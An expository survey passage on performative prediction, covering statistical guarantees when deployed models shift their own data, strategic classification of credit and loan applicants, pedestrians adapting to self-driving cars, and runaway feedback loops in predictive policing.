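A trial on part of the population is a common way to find out how people respond. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study trials whose participants react to the model's predictions, and derive upper bounds on how much worse the model may do in the population than in the sample. One part of the bound shrinks as the sample grows. Another depends on the share of people in the sample whose data change after deployment, so a larger sample does not reduce it if that share stays the same.

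They illustrate this with German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. The model predicts who will stay unemployed, so that job centers can offer training to those at high risk. Within 14 days, 1,816 people, or 3%, had changed in at least one recorded feature. With 95% confidence, the model's loss in the population exceeds its loss in the sample by at most 0.30, of which 0.01 comes from the limited sample and 0.29 from the response to the model. For comparison, predicting a 50% risk for everyone would produce a loss of about 0.69. The records do not include the predictions that job centers actually used, so the figures illustrate the bound but do not measure the effects of a real deployment.

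In a second exercise, Rodemann and colleagues simulated sending between 1% and 50% of job seekers to training that always works. The more people the program helped, the weaker the guarantee became. They describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The worst case for their bounds is that people's reactions make the predictions come true in the sample but fail in the population, as if drivers in a trial followed a routing app's forecasts while everyone else did the opposite. This combination seems unlikely, and a weaker upper bound does not mean the actual error has grown. They advise keeping the first model, trained before anyone reacted, and using the later data to estimate how strongly people respond.

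### What engineers know about the map

Most of these results require an upper limit on the sensitivity ε, which is difficult to establish from data. Suppose engineers deploy two models a distance r apart and find that the data distributions differ by s. This shows that ε is at least s/r, but the theorem requires an upper limit that holds for every pair of models, including those nobody has deployed. No finite number of deployments can establish that limit without knowledge of why people respond as they do.

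Even the effect of a single model can be hard to isolate. If a bank's score is a fixed function of an applicant's record, applicants with the same record always get the same score, so the bank can't tell whether the score or the record led to a default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recommend recording predictions along with outcomes, and note that randomizing some predictions can make the effect identifiable. Banks can randomize some scores within limits, but randomizing how a self-driving car treats pedestrians would be harder to justify.

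The standard map also has no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. If people adapt slowly, a model can pass the stability test only because the response has barely begun. Suppose the coin's bias moves a tenth of the way toward its new value in each round. After the forecaster announces 70%, the first retraining moves θ from 0.2 to 0.202, and an engineer might conclude the model is nearly stable. If the forecast stayed in place, the data would keep drifting until retraining gave 0.22.

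Farina and Perdomo extend their result on online algorithms to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. The extended result shows that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that actually arose. An engineer choosing a speed for the car needs to know what data a different history would have produced, which the result does not show. At 7 m/s the car is safe as long as people leave a gap of at least 1.2 seconds. If people accept a gap of 1.0 second after a year of meeting cars that always yield, the highest safe speed falls to 5 m/s. If they come to accept 0.5 seconds, which is the car's own reaction time, no speed is safe.

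## Statistical guarantees when deployment shifts the data

The car's safe speeds follow from a rule about how pedestrians behave. Engineers rarely have such a rule, but more often have records of past cases. Conformal prediction uses such records to produce a guarantee. It assumes almost nothing about how the cases arise, except that new ones come from the same source as the old.

Suppose a delivery robot predicts where a pedestrian will be one second later. Engineers take 99 recorded encounters that they did not use to build the predictor, measure how far off each prediction was and sort the errors. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 m, the robot keeps 0.8 m clear around every predicted position. In a new encounter, the pedestrian will be inside that margin with at least 90% probability. Statisticians call this probability the coverage.

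The proof requires the new encounter and the 99 old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds for any predictor, though a bad one needs a wide margin. Conformal risk control extends the idea from hits and misses to other losses, such as the share of a tumor that a scan-reading program overlooks. It picks a threshold that keeps the expected loss below a chosen limit α.

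Deployment can break exchangeability even if nothing else changes. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, describe engineers who record encounters with a robot that keeps no safety margin, compute the margin it needs and install it. The robot now moves differently, so the people and machines around it do too, and the recorded encounters, however many there are, no longer represent the new ones. Recording again leads to a new margin, which changes behavior again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

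### Loosening a threshold in small steps

One approach is to start from a setting that is safe however people respond, then move away from it slowly. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a single threshold. In its example, a lender's software automatically approves applicants whose predicted risk is below a cutoff and sends the rest to a human reviewer. At the strictest cutoff, the software approves nobody, so it makes no bad loans.

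In each round the lender collects fresh data under the current cutoff and looks for the loosest new cutoff that satisfies

measured loss + sampling margin + τ × (size of the step) ≤ α

The measured loss is the loss the new cutoff would have produced on the current data. The sampling margin allows for error from the limited number of cases. The last term guards against the response to the new cutoff, which the current data can't reflect.

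Let α be 0.10, the sampling margin 0.02 and τ 0.5. If loosening the cutoff by 0.1 would have given a loss of 0.03 on the current data, the sum is 0.03 + 0.02 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.10. This equals α, so the lender may take that step. The last term is sure to cover the response to the new cutoff only if τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity, which is the most that the distribution of losses can move per unit of change in the cutoff. If the sensitivity is 0.8, the response can add 0.08 instead of 0.05, and the true loss may reach 0.13.

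The next round starts from data that already include the response to the last step, so the guard only has to cover one step. The procedure stops when the steps fall below a set minimum. With probability at least 1 − δ, every cutoff it uses is safe and the last one is not much stricter than necessary. If the samples are too small for the chosen τ, the procedure stays at the strictest cutoff.

Repeated retraining, by contrast, approached the car's safe speed of 7 m/s from above, and every version along the way was unsafe. Suppose the engineers had started at 5 m/s instead. People who leave a gap of 1.2 seconds would step out when the car was 6 m away. A car can stop within 6 m from 5.6 m/s, so the engineers could raise the speed to that. People would then step out at about 6.8 m, which permits 6.1 m/s. Repeating this step would bring the speed toward 7 m/s from below with every version safe,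 as long as people leave more room for a faster car.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested the method on credit records after roughly balancing the numbers of good and bad borrowers. Simulated applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough for approval. The loss limit was 0.3, meaning at most 30% of all applicants would get automatic approval and then fall seriously behind on payments. With 2,000 cases per round and δ = 0.1, the method guaranteed a final loss between 0.218 and 0.3.

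The researchers calculated that the sensitivity was at most 1.38 by multiplying the share of bad borrowers, 0.432, by the greatest density of their predicted risks, 3.20. They could calculate this because they had written the applicants' response themselves. With τ at 1 or 2, almost no runs ended outside the promised range. Failures exceeded the permitted 10% only when τ fell to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2, so the true sensitivity was probably well below 1.38.

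In a second experiment, the aim was to limit rare large losses, measured by the average of the worst 10% of losses. The method then requires a much larger τ, ten times the sensitivity, because a change that falls entirely within the worst tenth counts ten times as much in that average as in the average of all losses.

### When feedback is too strong

*Performative Risk Control* assumes the limit on sensitivity and provides a guarantee at each step. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) ask what any procedure could guarantee once retraining has settled on a performatively stable model. They measure sensitivity, L, with total variation distance instead of the earth mover's distance. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It suits the problem because coverage is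 the probability of an event, that the outcome falls in the predicted set.

A prediction set that contains every possible outcome has perfect coverage but is useless. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if the sensitivity L is 1 or more, no procedure with finite data can guarantee, in every environment with that sensitivity, both the promised coverage at the stable model and sets that sometimes exclude an outcome.

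The proof uses two environments that look alike. A forecaster announces a probability θ that a borrower will default. The actual probability is θ + 0.001 in the first environment, up to a maximum of 0.999, and θ − 0.001 in the second, down to a minimum of 0.001. When the forecaster announces 50%, for example, borrowers default 50.1% of the time in the first and 49.9% in the second. Retraining gradually raises the forecast to 99.9% in the first environment and lowers it to 0.1% in the second. With a target of 90%, the only useful prediction set is then "default" in the first and "repay" in the second. A forecaster who can't tell the environments apart must either include both outcomes in the set or risk being wrong almost every time.

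Enough data would distinguish these two environments, but for any amount of data there is another pair with a smaller gap. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers all environments with L ≥ 1. A particular system with L = 1.2 could still have a guarantee, but its engineers would have to know more about it than L.

Below 1, useful coverage is possible but costs more data. Suppose the default rate is a + Lθ in one environment and a + d + Lθ in another. The two differ by d under any given forecast, but their stable models differ by d/(1 − L), the same amplification that moved the coin's forecast from 0.2 to 0.222. At L = 0.9, a difference of one percentage point grows to ten. To get the stable model right within a given error, the forecaster has to detect a difference that is smaller by the factor 1 − L. Since the data needed to detect a difference grow with the inverse of its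 square, the requirement grows as

1/(1 − L)²

The minimum amount of data is 4 times as large at L = 0.5, and 100 times as large at L = 0.9, as it is without feedback (L = 0). A retraining method comes close to this minimum if the loss is smooth and strongly convex. A more general method may need 1/(1 − L)³ times as much data, or 1,000 times as much at L = 0.9. In simulations, keeping the shortfall in coverage below two percentage points took about 107/(1 − L)² + 97 cases, which is roughly 200 without feedback and 1,300 at L = 0.7.

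The positive results rest on what Mahrous and Di Pietro call a transfer theorem. Engineers first retrain until the model is within a distance r of the stable one, then freeze it, deploy it and calibrate on new cases. The usual counting argument gives coverage of 1 − α for the deployed model. Moving to the stable model changes the probability of any event by at most Lr, so its coverage is at least 1 − α − Lr. With L = 0.5, r = 0.04 and a target of 90%, coverage for the stable model is at least 88%. In a simulation with credit records, the coverage of intervals calibrated on pre-deployment data fell well below 90% as applicants' manipulation grew, while this method's coverage stayed close to 90%, with wider intervals.

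The theorem allows the data to depend on the predictor but not on the width of the interval around it. With Binny and Dixit's robot, people respond partly to the margin itself, so installing a newly calibrated margin counts as another deployment.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also use a lending example to show where L comes from. A bank lends to everyone whose credit score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above a cutoff. Getting a loan changes a person's chance of default, say by 0.2. Moving the cutoff affects only the people whose decision flips. If the density of scores is at most 3, moving the cutoff by 0.01 flips at most 3% of decisions and shifts the distribution by at most 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006. So L is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the bank needs about six times as much data as it would without feedback.

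L also depends on units. If the bank measures its cutoff in percentage points, L becomes 0.006, although borrowers behave the same way. In the proof, the model is a probability, so it shares a scale with the outcome. Because a cutoff and a default rate don't share a scale, the bank should be careful about reading much into whether its L is above or below 1.

### Guarantees about the long run

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes another approach, which makes no assumptions about how the data change. The method keeps a working error rate and adjusts it after each outcome. With a target of 10% and the paper's usual step size, each hit (an outcome inside the predicted interval) raises the working rate by 0.0005, which narrows the next interval, and each miss lowers it by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. These adjustments balance only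 if one outcome in ten is a miss. The working rate can't drift far, because once it falls below zero the interval includes everything and no miss can occur. The share of misses over T rounds is therefore within 181/T of the target, whatever produced the data. This margin is 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1 point after about 18,000.

In practice, the method did much better than this bound. Gibbs and Candès tested it on predictions of stock price volatility and presented results for four stocks, which they chose from twelve because a fixed method clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed method's intervals missed the swings of the 2008 crisis, while the adaptive method's local coverage stayed near 90%.

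The result holds even if people respond to the system or an adversary chooses the data, but it concerns only the average. The misses may all come in the weeks after pedestrians change their habits, and a long period without misses before or after can offset them in the average. Gibbs and Candès bound the error over shorter periods in a follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), where they concede that their original short-term guarantee needed assumptions that rarely hold in practice.

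Requiring an exact average also has a drawback when conditions are stable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, point out that the number of misses varies even when intervals are perfectly calibrated. Over 10,000 rounds with a 10% error rate, the number is typically within about 30 of 1,000. A method that must stay within 5 sometimes has to make its intervals too wide or too narrow. They prove that a constraint no tighter than this natural variation does not increase the order of the error, and that any tighter constraint does.

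The adaptive method also requires feedback on every outcome, which is not always available. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies the same missing feedback in language models whose errors can be observed only when the system releases an answer. It proves that without this feedback, no procedure that ever releases an answer can guarantee control of the risk at all times under arbitrary shift. In 16 transfers from one dataset to another, fixed and adaptive methods missed the target 14 times, while a monitor that received every outcome and withheld answers it could not certify met the target every time.

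### Policies that gather their own data

Some systems change which cases they encounter but not what follows from a given action in a given case. Statisticians call this feedback covariate shift if the choice of new cases depends on earlier data. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), researchers first formalized it in 2022 for the design of biological molecules, where a model trained on past experiments proposes the next ones.

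This kind of shift is easier to handle because the system knows its own policy. Suppose a cautious car passes parked vehicles slowly 90% of the time and quickly 10% of the time, and has to brake hard in 1% of slow passes and 5% of fast ones, or 1.4% of passes overall. Engineers can calculate that a car making half its passes quickly would brake hard in 3% of them, without building it. If the limit is 2%, they can allow up to a quarter of passes to be fast. Prinster and colleagues' method automatically chooses such a mixture of a safe and an ambitious policy, and guarantees that the expected loss stays within the limit.

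Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim to keep the risk below the limit with high probability in every round, while the policy keeps learning from data collected by earlier policies. They estimate each candidate policy's risk by reweighting all past cases. The weights account for every order in which the cases could have arisen under the sequence of policies. Because the number of orders grows very quickly, they use an approximation.

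Choosing the best policy among those that look safe makes it more likely to pick one whose risk was underestimated by chance. Guo and colleagues therefore add a margin to account for the largest underestimation among all the candidate policies, and deploy a policy known to be safe if no candidate passes. In a simulation of breast cancer diagnosis with a 4% limit on missed cancers, a simpler version that controls only the expected risk stayed below the limit from the start, with 50 initial cases and 20 more added each round. Competing methods needed more data to stay below it.

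The high-probability guarantee is asymptotic, so it is weakest in the early rounds, when data are scarcest. It also assumes that the situations the system encounters come from a fixed distribution. Prinster and colleagues note that their argument also needs a stationary environment. If the car passes quickly more often and people respond by stepping out closer to it, the 5% in the example rises. The reweighting is then wrong because it corrects for how often the car takes each action, but not for changes in what happens afterwards.

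### Finding L or τ in the field

*Performative Risk Control* calls the sensitivity "typically unknown" and suggests choosing τ from knowledge of the domain. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating L from pilot deployments. Comparing two deployments gives only a lower bound on sensitivity, so a pilot can show that feedback is too strong but not that it is weak enough.

Even finding out whether predictions affect outcomes can be difficult. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes randomized tests that can detect this effect before anyone trains a model, and identifies settings where the tests would need prohibitively many cases. A hospital could instead exempt a group of patients from the model's influence and compare their outcomes with those of other patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that this is difficult for models that predict readmission or death, presumably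 because it means withholding help that the model would have triggered.

In the lending example, the bank can find L without comparing every possible pair of models if it knows that the cutoff affects applicants only by determining who gets a loan. L is then the product of two quantities the bank can measure. It can use existing records to count the applicants with scores near any given cutoff, and it can approve some borderline applicants at random to estimate how much a loan changes the chance of default. But this product underestimates L if applicants also rework their applications to get over the cutoff.

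More data on the old population can't make up for poor knowledge of how the population responds to deployment. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) proves this for a family of distribution maps whose parameters are known only to lie within certain intervals. The error bound contains a term proportional to the width of those intervals, and more data doesn't remove it.

A lender that loosens its cutoff in steps could at least check τ by comparing the measured loss before and after each step. But small steps make this check imprecise. With 2,000 cases per round and a loss near 0.3, the difference between two measured losses has a standard error of about 0.014. After a step of 0.02, the estimate of the sensitivity has a standard error of about 0.7, half of the 1.38 that Li, Chen and colleagues calculated. With 20,000 cases per round, that standard error would fall to about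 0.2, but the estimate would still describe the step just taken, not the next one.

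## People who adapt to a known decision rule

An institution can try to calculate how much people will change their behavior from what they gain and give up by changing it, instead of measuring the change after each deployment. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that learns from data that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of unread books, and the number of books stops predicting how well a child will do.

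Their model is a game with two moves. The institution first publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects people according to their features x. Each person then sees the rule and may change x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). If acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, a person's best response is

Δ(x) = the x′ that maximizes f(x′) − c(x, x′)

People therefore change their features only if they can get accepted at a cost of no more than 1, and they choose the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted. The institution moves first, so it can look for the rule that, once everyone has responded, will best sort people by their original features.

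### A published credit cutoff

Suppose a bank approves everyone with a credit score of 600 or more, approval is worth 1 to each applicant, and each point costs 0.02 to fake. Faking 50 points costs 1, so everyone with a score from 550 to 599 fakes the missing points, assuming that someone at 550 goes ahead despite only breaking even. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) gives the general form for a cutoff t and a largest worthwhile move C: people between t − C and t move to exactly t, and everyone else stays put.

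Suppose a bank approves loan applicants who score 600 or more. Of 1,000 applicants, 600 have real scores that high and a default rate of 4%, so the bank promises its investors a default rate of at most 5%. Another 200 have real scores from 550 to 599 and a default rate of 14%. Once the cutoff is public, these applicants fake scores of 600 or more, which does not change their default rate. The bank approves all 800, and 24 + 28 = 52 of them default, so the default rate is 6.5% and the bank breaks its promise.

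Now the bank raises the bar to 650. People with real scores from 600 to 649 fake a score of 650, while those below 600 would have to pay more than 1 to reach 650. The bank approves the same 600 people it would have approved without any faking, and the default rate returns to 4%.

The bank could have worked this out without a trial deployment only because it knew the cost of a point. If the true cost is 0.01, people can raise their scores by 100 points, so a bar of 650 admits everyone who started at 550 or above, and the default rate is 6.5% again.

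The cost in this example is separable, meaning it has the form max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}. Everyone who moves therefore goes to the accepted point with the lowest c₂, and the institution only has to choose how high that lowest value should be, however many features the rule uses. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for separable costs. For general costs, they prove that even coming close to the best possible accuracy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were only roughly right.

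### Who pays for the higher bar

The bar of 650 restores the bank's default rate but harms people the bank always wanted to lend to. If the 250 applicants with real scores from 600 to 649 are spread evenly, they have to fake about 25 points on average, which costs them half of what the loan is worth.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define a decision rule's social burden as the minimum cost a person would incur to be accepted, averaged over everyone who deserves acceptance. For a broad class of cost functions, they prove that when people game the rules, any rule more accurate than the ordinary cutoff also imposes a higher burden. The most accurate rule has the highest burden of all the rules worth considering, so they suggest that institutions choose a cutoff between the ordinary one and the most accurate one.

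The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose a point costs one group 0.04 instead of 0.02. Its members can afford only 25 points, so the bank rejects those with real scores from 600 to 624, although it accepts people in the other group with the same real scores. Members with real scores from 625 to 649 are accepted but pay twice as much as their counterparts in the other group. The burden can differ between groups even when their costs are equal. In a sample of 301,536 credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the cutoff therefore widened the gap in burden between them.

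The bank can avoid the contest by adding randomness to its rule. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the game to rules that accept people with some probability. Suppose the chance of approval rises steadily from 0 at a score of 570 to 1 at 630. If a loan is worth 1, each extra point is worth 1/60, or about 0.017, but costs 0.02 to fake. Nobody gains by faking, so the scores keep their old meaning and the bank can calculate its default rate from past data. However, luck decides which applicants with scores between 570 and 630 get a loan.

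Both remedies fail if people can change their features with almost no effort. If the cost of raising a score by one point is below 0.004, even a cutoff of 850, the top of the scale, can't exclude everyone who starts below 600. Under the random rule, the chance of acceptance would have to rise so slowly with the score that the rule would be nearly a lottery. A program that screens job applications by their wording may be close to this case, since rewriting a résumé takes little effort.

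### Gaming and improvement

So far, faking has changed scores but not default rates. But if applicants raise their scores by paying off debts, they may become better borrowers. Suppose this lowers the default rate of the 200 people below 600 from 14% to 4%. The bank then approves 800 people and 32 of them default, so its default rate is still 4%. Raising the required score would only do harm. Scores rise in the same way whether applicants fake or improve, so the bank can't tell which happened until the loans fall due.

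*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) formally defines the difference between improvement and gaming. A person's response to a decision rule is an intervention, which sets some features from outside instead of letting them arise as usual. A rule rewards improvement if these interventions raise the average of the quality the institution cares about, and otherwise it rewards gaming.

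Suppose a company favors applicants who contribute to open-source software. The rule rewards improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but it rewards gaming if good engineers merely tend to contribute more. Past data can show the same correlation in both cases.

Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reward improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which. Suppose someone had a method that always found such a rule when one existed. To learn whether X affects Y or Y affects X, they could name Y as the quality to improve and specify that people can change X freely but nothing else. If X affects Y, some rule will lead people to improve Y, and the method will find it. If Y affects X, no such rule exists, and the method will find none. Repeating this for each pair of linked variables reveals which one affects the other, which observational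 data alone generally can't do.

Miller and colleagues' proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect. They add that their results do not by themselves show that the problem is hard, because designers can do causal inference with experiments or further assumptions. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes earlier methods that learn from people's responses to published rules, but these methods predict numbers and do not cover accept-or-reject decisions.

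Designers can't avoid the problem by using only features that cause the quality they want. A coding test does not itself make anyone a better engineer, but it rewards improvement if studying is the easiest way to pass, and gaming if buying the answers is easier. The outcome depends on how hard each option is for people, as well as on cause and effect.

### A field experiment in Kenya

An institution can measure those costs. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and gave them an app that recorded over 1,000 indicators of how they used their phones. The app imitated Kenyan lending apps, which use such data to decide who gets credit.

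In the early weeks, the app either paid people a flat amount or rewarded a single behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviors and most of the amounts at random so they could estimate how strongly each behavior responds to rewards. In their model, the change in a behavior equals the reward per action divided by a cost parameter, which was about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. A reward of one cent per action would produce about 29 extra texts a week, but two extra calls.

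In the final phase, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they had, for example, a high income. The researchers randomly assigned either a standard rule, which assumed that behavior would stay the same, or a robust rule, which accounted for estimates of how hard each behavior was to change. For income, the standard rule subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule subtracted only 0.107 cents, because texts are easy to manipulate. Some people saw the formula, while others knew only what the app was trying to guess.

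The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid and what each person's actual characteristic warranted, across all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

| Rule | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed | Model's prediction for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 | $7.78 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 | $4.02 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule had an error 9.3% above that of the hidden standard rule. The difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant across all characteristics (p = 0.021), but not for income alone (p = 0.495).

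This is good evidence that anticipating manipulation helps, though phone use was a weak predictor of income from the start, explaining only about 3% of the variation. The model also greatly overestimated how much people would exploit the standard rule. Its prediction for the robust rule was much more accurate, but the actual error was still slightly higher than predicted. A safety guarantee would need an upper limit on the error, which is more than an estimate of the average.

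Ability to manipulate also varied between people. Those at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as those at the 10th, and this kind of inequality makes a higher threshold unfair.

Many lenders see each applicant only once. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulated this by repeatedly drawing one rewarded week per person from their data. On average, the resulting cost estimates almost exactly matched those from the full data. Asking people to guess the costs is cheaper but less accurate. The guesses of 171 survey respondents correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs.

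### Imperfect knowledge and secrecy

Few people know a rule exactly or calculate their best response to it. Milli and colleagues concede this, and *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) notes that researchers still typically assume an idealized best response. In the model in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), people partly copy each other instead of optimizing, which reduces the harm to the institution.

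The bank can keep its promise despite this kind of error. With a bar of 650, nobody with a real score below 600 gets a loan as long as nobody fakes more than 50 points. If some people at 620 don't know the rule or refuse to fake, the bank loses good customers but takes on no extra defaults. The bank therefore needs only an upper limit on how many points people fake, rather than an exact prediction.

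People also get better at gaming a decision rule over time. Milli and colleagues mention romance authors who shared ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations in private chat groups. Milli and colleagues suggest that an institution could start with the ordinary cutoff and raise it gradually as people learn. This spares applicants some of the burden, but the bank would keep its promise only if the cutoff rose at least as fast as people learned.

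The experiment in Kenya offers some support for secrecy. When people did not see the formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when they did. The hidden standard rule was also more accurate than the disclosed robust one. Secrecy therefore helped while the formula stayed hidden, and the robust rule reduced the loss of accuracy when it was disclosed.

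Hardt and colleagues point out that decision rules can leak and that outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day. The lender could not have detected the scheme from its default rate before that day.

An institution that hides its rule also loses its basis for predicting how people will respond. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who respond to their own estimate of a hidden rule. It finds that an institution can make errors if it assumes they respond to the real rule, even when their estimate is close to it. If the rule is secret, a guarantee also depends on nobody working it out, which is hard to monitor.

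A decision rule is safer if it relies on facts that predate it. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) excludes past criminal history and medical diagnoses from its model because people can't change them in response to incentives. But a bank that relies on past financial records is protected only for its first applicants, since later ones can build their records with the rule in mind.

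### Pedestrians and automated cars

Pedestrians can learn a self-driving car's decision rule by watching how it behaves. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyzes crossing the street as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose if neither does. Suppose a pedestrian values crossing now at 1 and being hit at −100,000. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 100,000. Most people consider the risk too high with human drivers, who may be drunk or distracted, but a car that reliably yields removes this deterrent.

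Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), an earlier summary of the analysis, predicts that pedestrians will cross at will if the car has enough distance to brake, and that automated cars will be slow in dense cities. A well-informed pedestrian would therefore never step out within the 15 m that the car in the earlier example needs to stop. The danger comes from people who have seen the car yield at 20 m and assume that it can also stop at 12 m. Their mistakes break the guarantee, whereas people who respond imperfectly in the loan example do no harm to the bank's promise.

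The prediction also depends on people recognizing which cars drive themselves, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. Waymo's driverless taxis are easy to recognize by the conspicuous sensors on their roofs. Yet when a reporter for Tech Brew (2023) took five rides in San Francisco, pedestrians and drivers kept well away from the car, apparently unsure what it would do.

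Later reports describe changes in the cars more than in the people around them. Around the start of 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded over a dozen Waymo cars in one week that did not stop for him at a crosswalk. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that the company told him its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks*, Fowler said he could make a car stop by darting into the street, but he chose not to. If cars stop only for people who look certain to cross, pedestrians have a reason to step out more abruptly.

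In June 2025, an engineering professor saw a Waymo car creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. Waymo said it wants its cars to be assertive so that they blend in and are more predictable. WSJ's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that the cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. More assertive cars may restore some of the deterrent to stepping in front of them, but they also change the rule pedestrians are adapting to.

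These are isolated observations, and none measures whether people now step out closer to automated cars. To find out, researchers would have to record how close automated and human-driven cars are when people step out on the same streets, and repeat the measurements as people gain experience. Cities could also restrict where people can step out. Millard-Ball mentions fences between the sidewalk and the road, which would keep people at a distance whatever they had learned about the cars.

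## Systems that gather their own evidence: predictive policing and recommendation

A system can distort its own evidence even if nobody changes their behavior in response to it. When police software sends patrols to one neighborhood, the department gets records of what officers see there but not of what they would have seen elsewhere. Likewise, a video app records people's responses only to the videos it shows them. The distribution map D(θ), which gives the data that result from deploying a model, then depends on the model simply because the model's output determines which observations are recorded.

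When a system gathers its own evidence, the assumptions of a guarantee are hard to check. If a guarantee assumes that police records represent the whole city, the records can't show that this is false, because they contain nothing from streets where no officer went.

### Two areas and one officer

The simplest version of the policing loop has one officer and two areas, A and B, and the aim is to patrol each area in proportion to its crime. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent this loop as an urn of red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, goes to the matching area and returns the ball to the urn. If the officer sees a crime there, the department adds another ball of that color, so the mix of balls is both the crime record and the patrol plan.

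Suppose a patrol is equally likely to see a crime in either area. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at a level that depends on chance and on the balls the urn starts with. If it starts with one ball of each color, every long-run split between the areas is equally likely. The department may end up sending 80% of its patrols to A even though A has no more crime than B.

Now suppose a patrol sees a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. The right share of patrols for B is 11/21, or 52.4%. If B gets a share b of the patrols, its share of newly recorded crimes is

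0.11b / (0.11b + 0.10(1 − b))

This is 52.4% when b is 50%, 62.3% when b is 60%, and 90.8% when b is 90%. It is always higher than b, so the new records keep moving patrols toward B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share approaches 100% with probability 1.

The proof concerns the long run, which can be very long when the rates are this close. An urn that starts with ten balls of each color and follows its average path would need nearly 800 years of daily patrols before B got twice as many as A. Over any shorter period, luck in the early draws can easily matter more than the difference in crime. The process is faster if the difference is larger, or if the department drops old records.

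### Oakland

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's summary *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) describes a study in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed how predictive software may amplify bias in police records. They simulated the use of PredPol, a program that Los Angeles and other US cities have used, to find drug crime in Oakland, California. They used public health data to estimate the true amount of drug crime.

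Ensign and colleagues fitted their urn to the same data. The urn started with 609 and 379 balls, the numbers of incidents recorded in the two areas that had the most. The estimated true rates were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols. Each ball also had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate software that discards old records. When only crimes that officers discovered added balls to the urn, the share of patrols sent to the first area moved toward 100%.

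PredPol itself uses a formula from the study of earthquake aftershocks. Its predicted crime rate for an area at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the area's background rate and the sum runs over incidents recorded at earlier times tᵢ. Each incident adds θ expected incidents in total, and ω sets how quickly this effect fades. A new record therefore raises the prediction in the short term, whether crime has risen or officers have merely spent more time in the area.

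Ensign and colleagues also used PredPol to simulate a year of patrols 300 times. Its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right share. The 100% figure therefore applies to the urn model, not to PredPol, and neither result comes from actual patrols.

### Correcting for where police went

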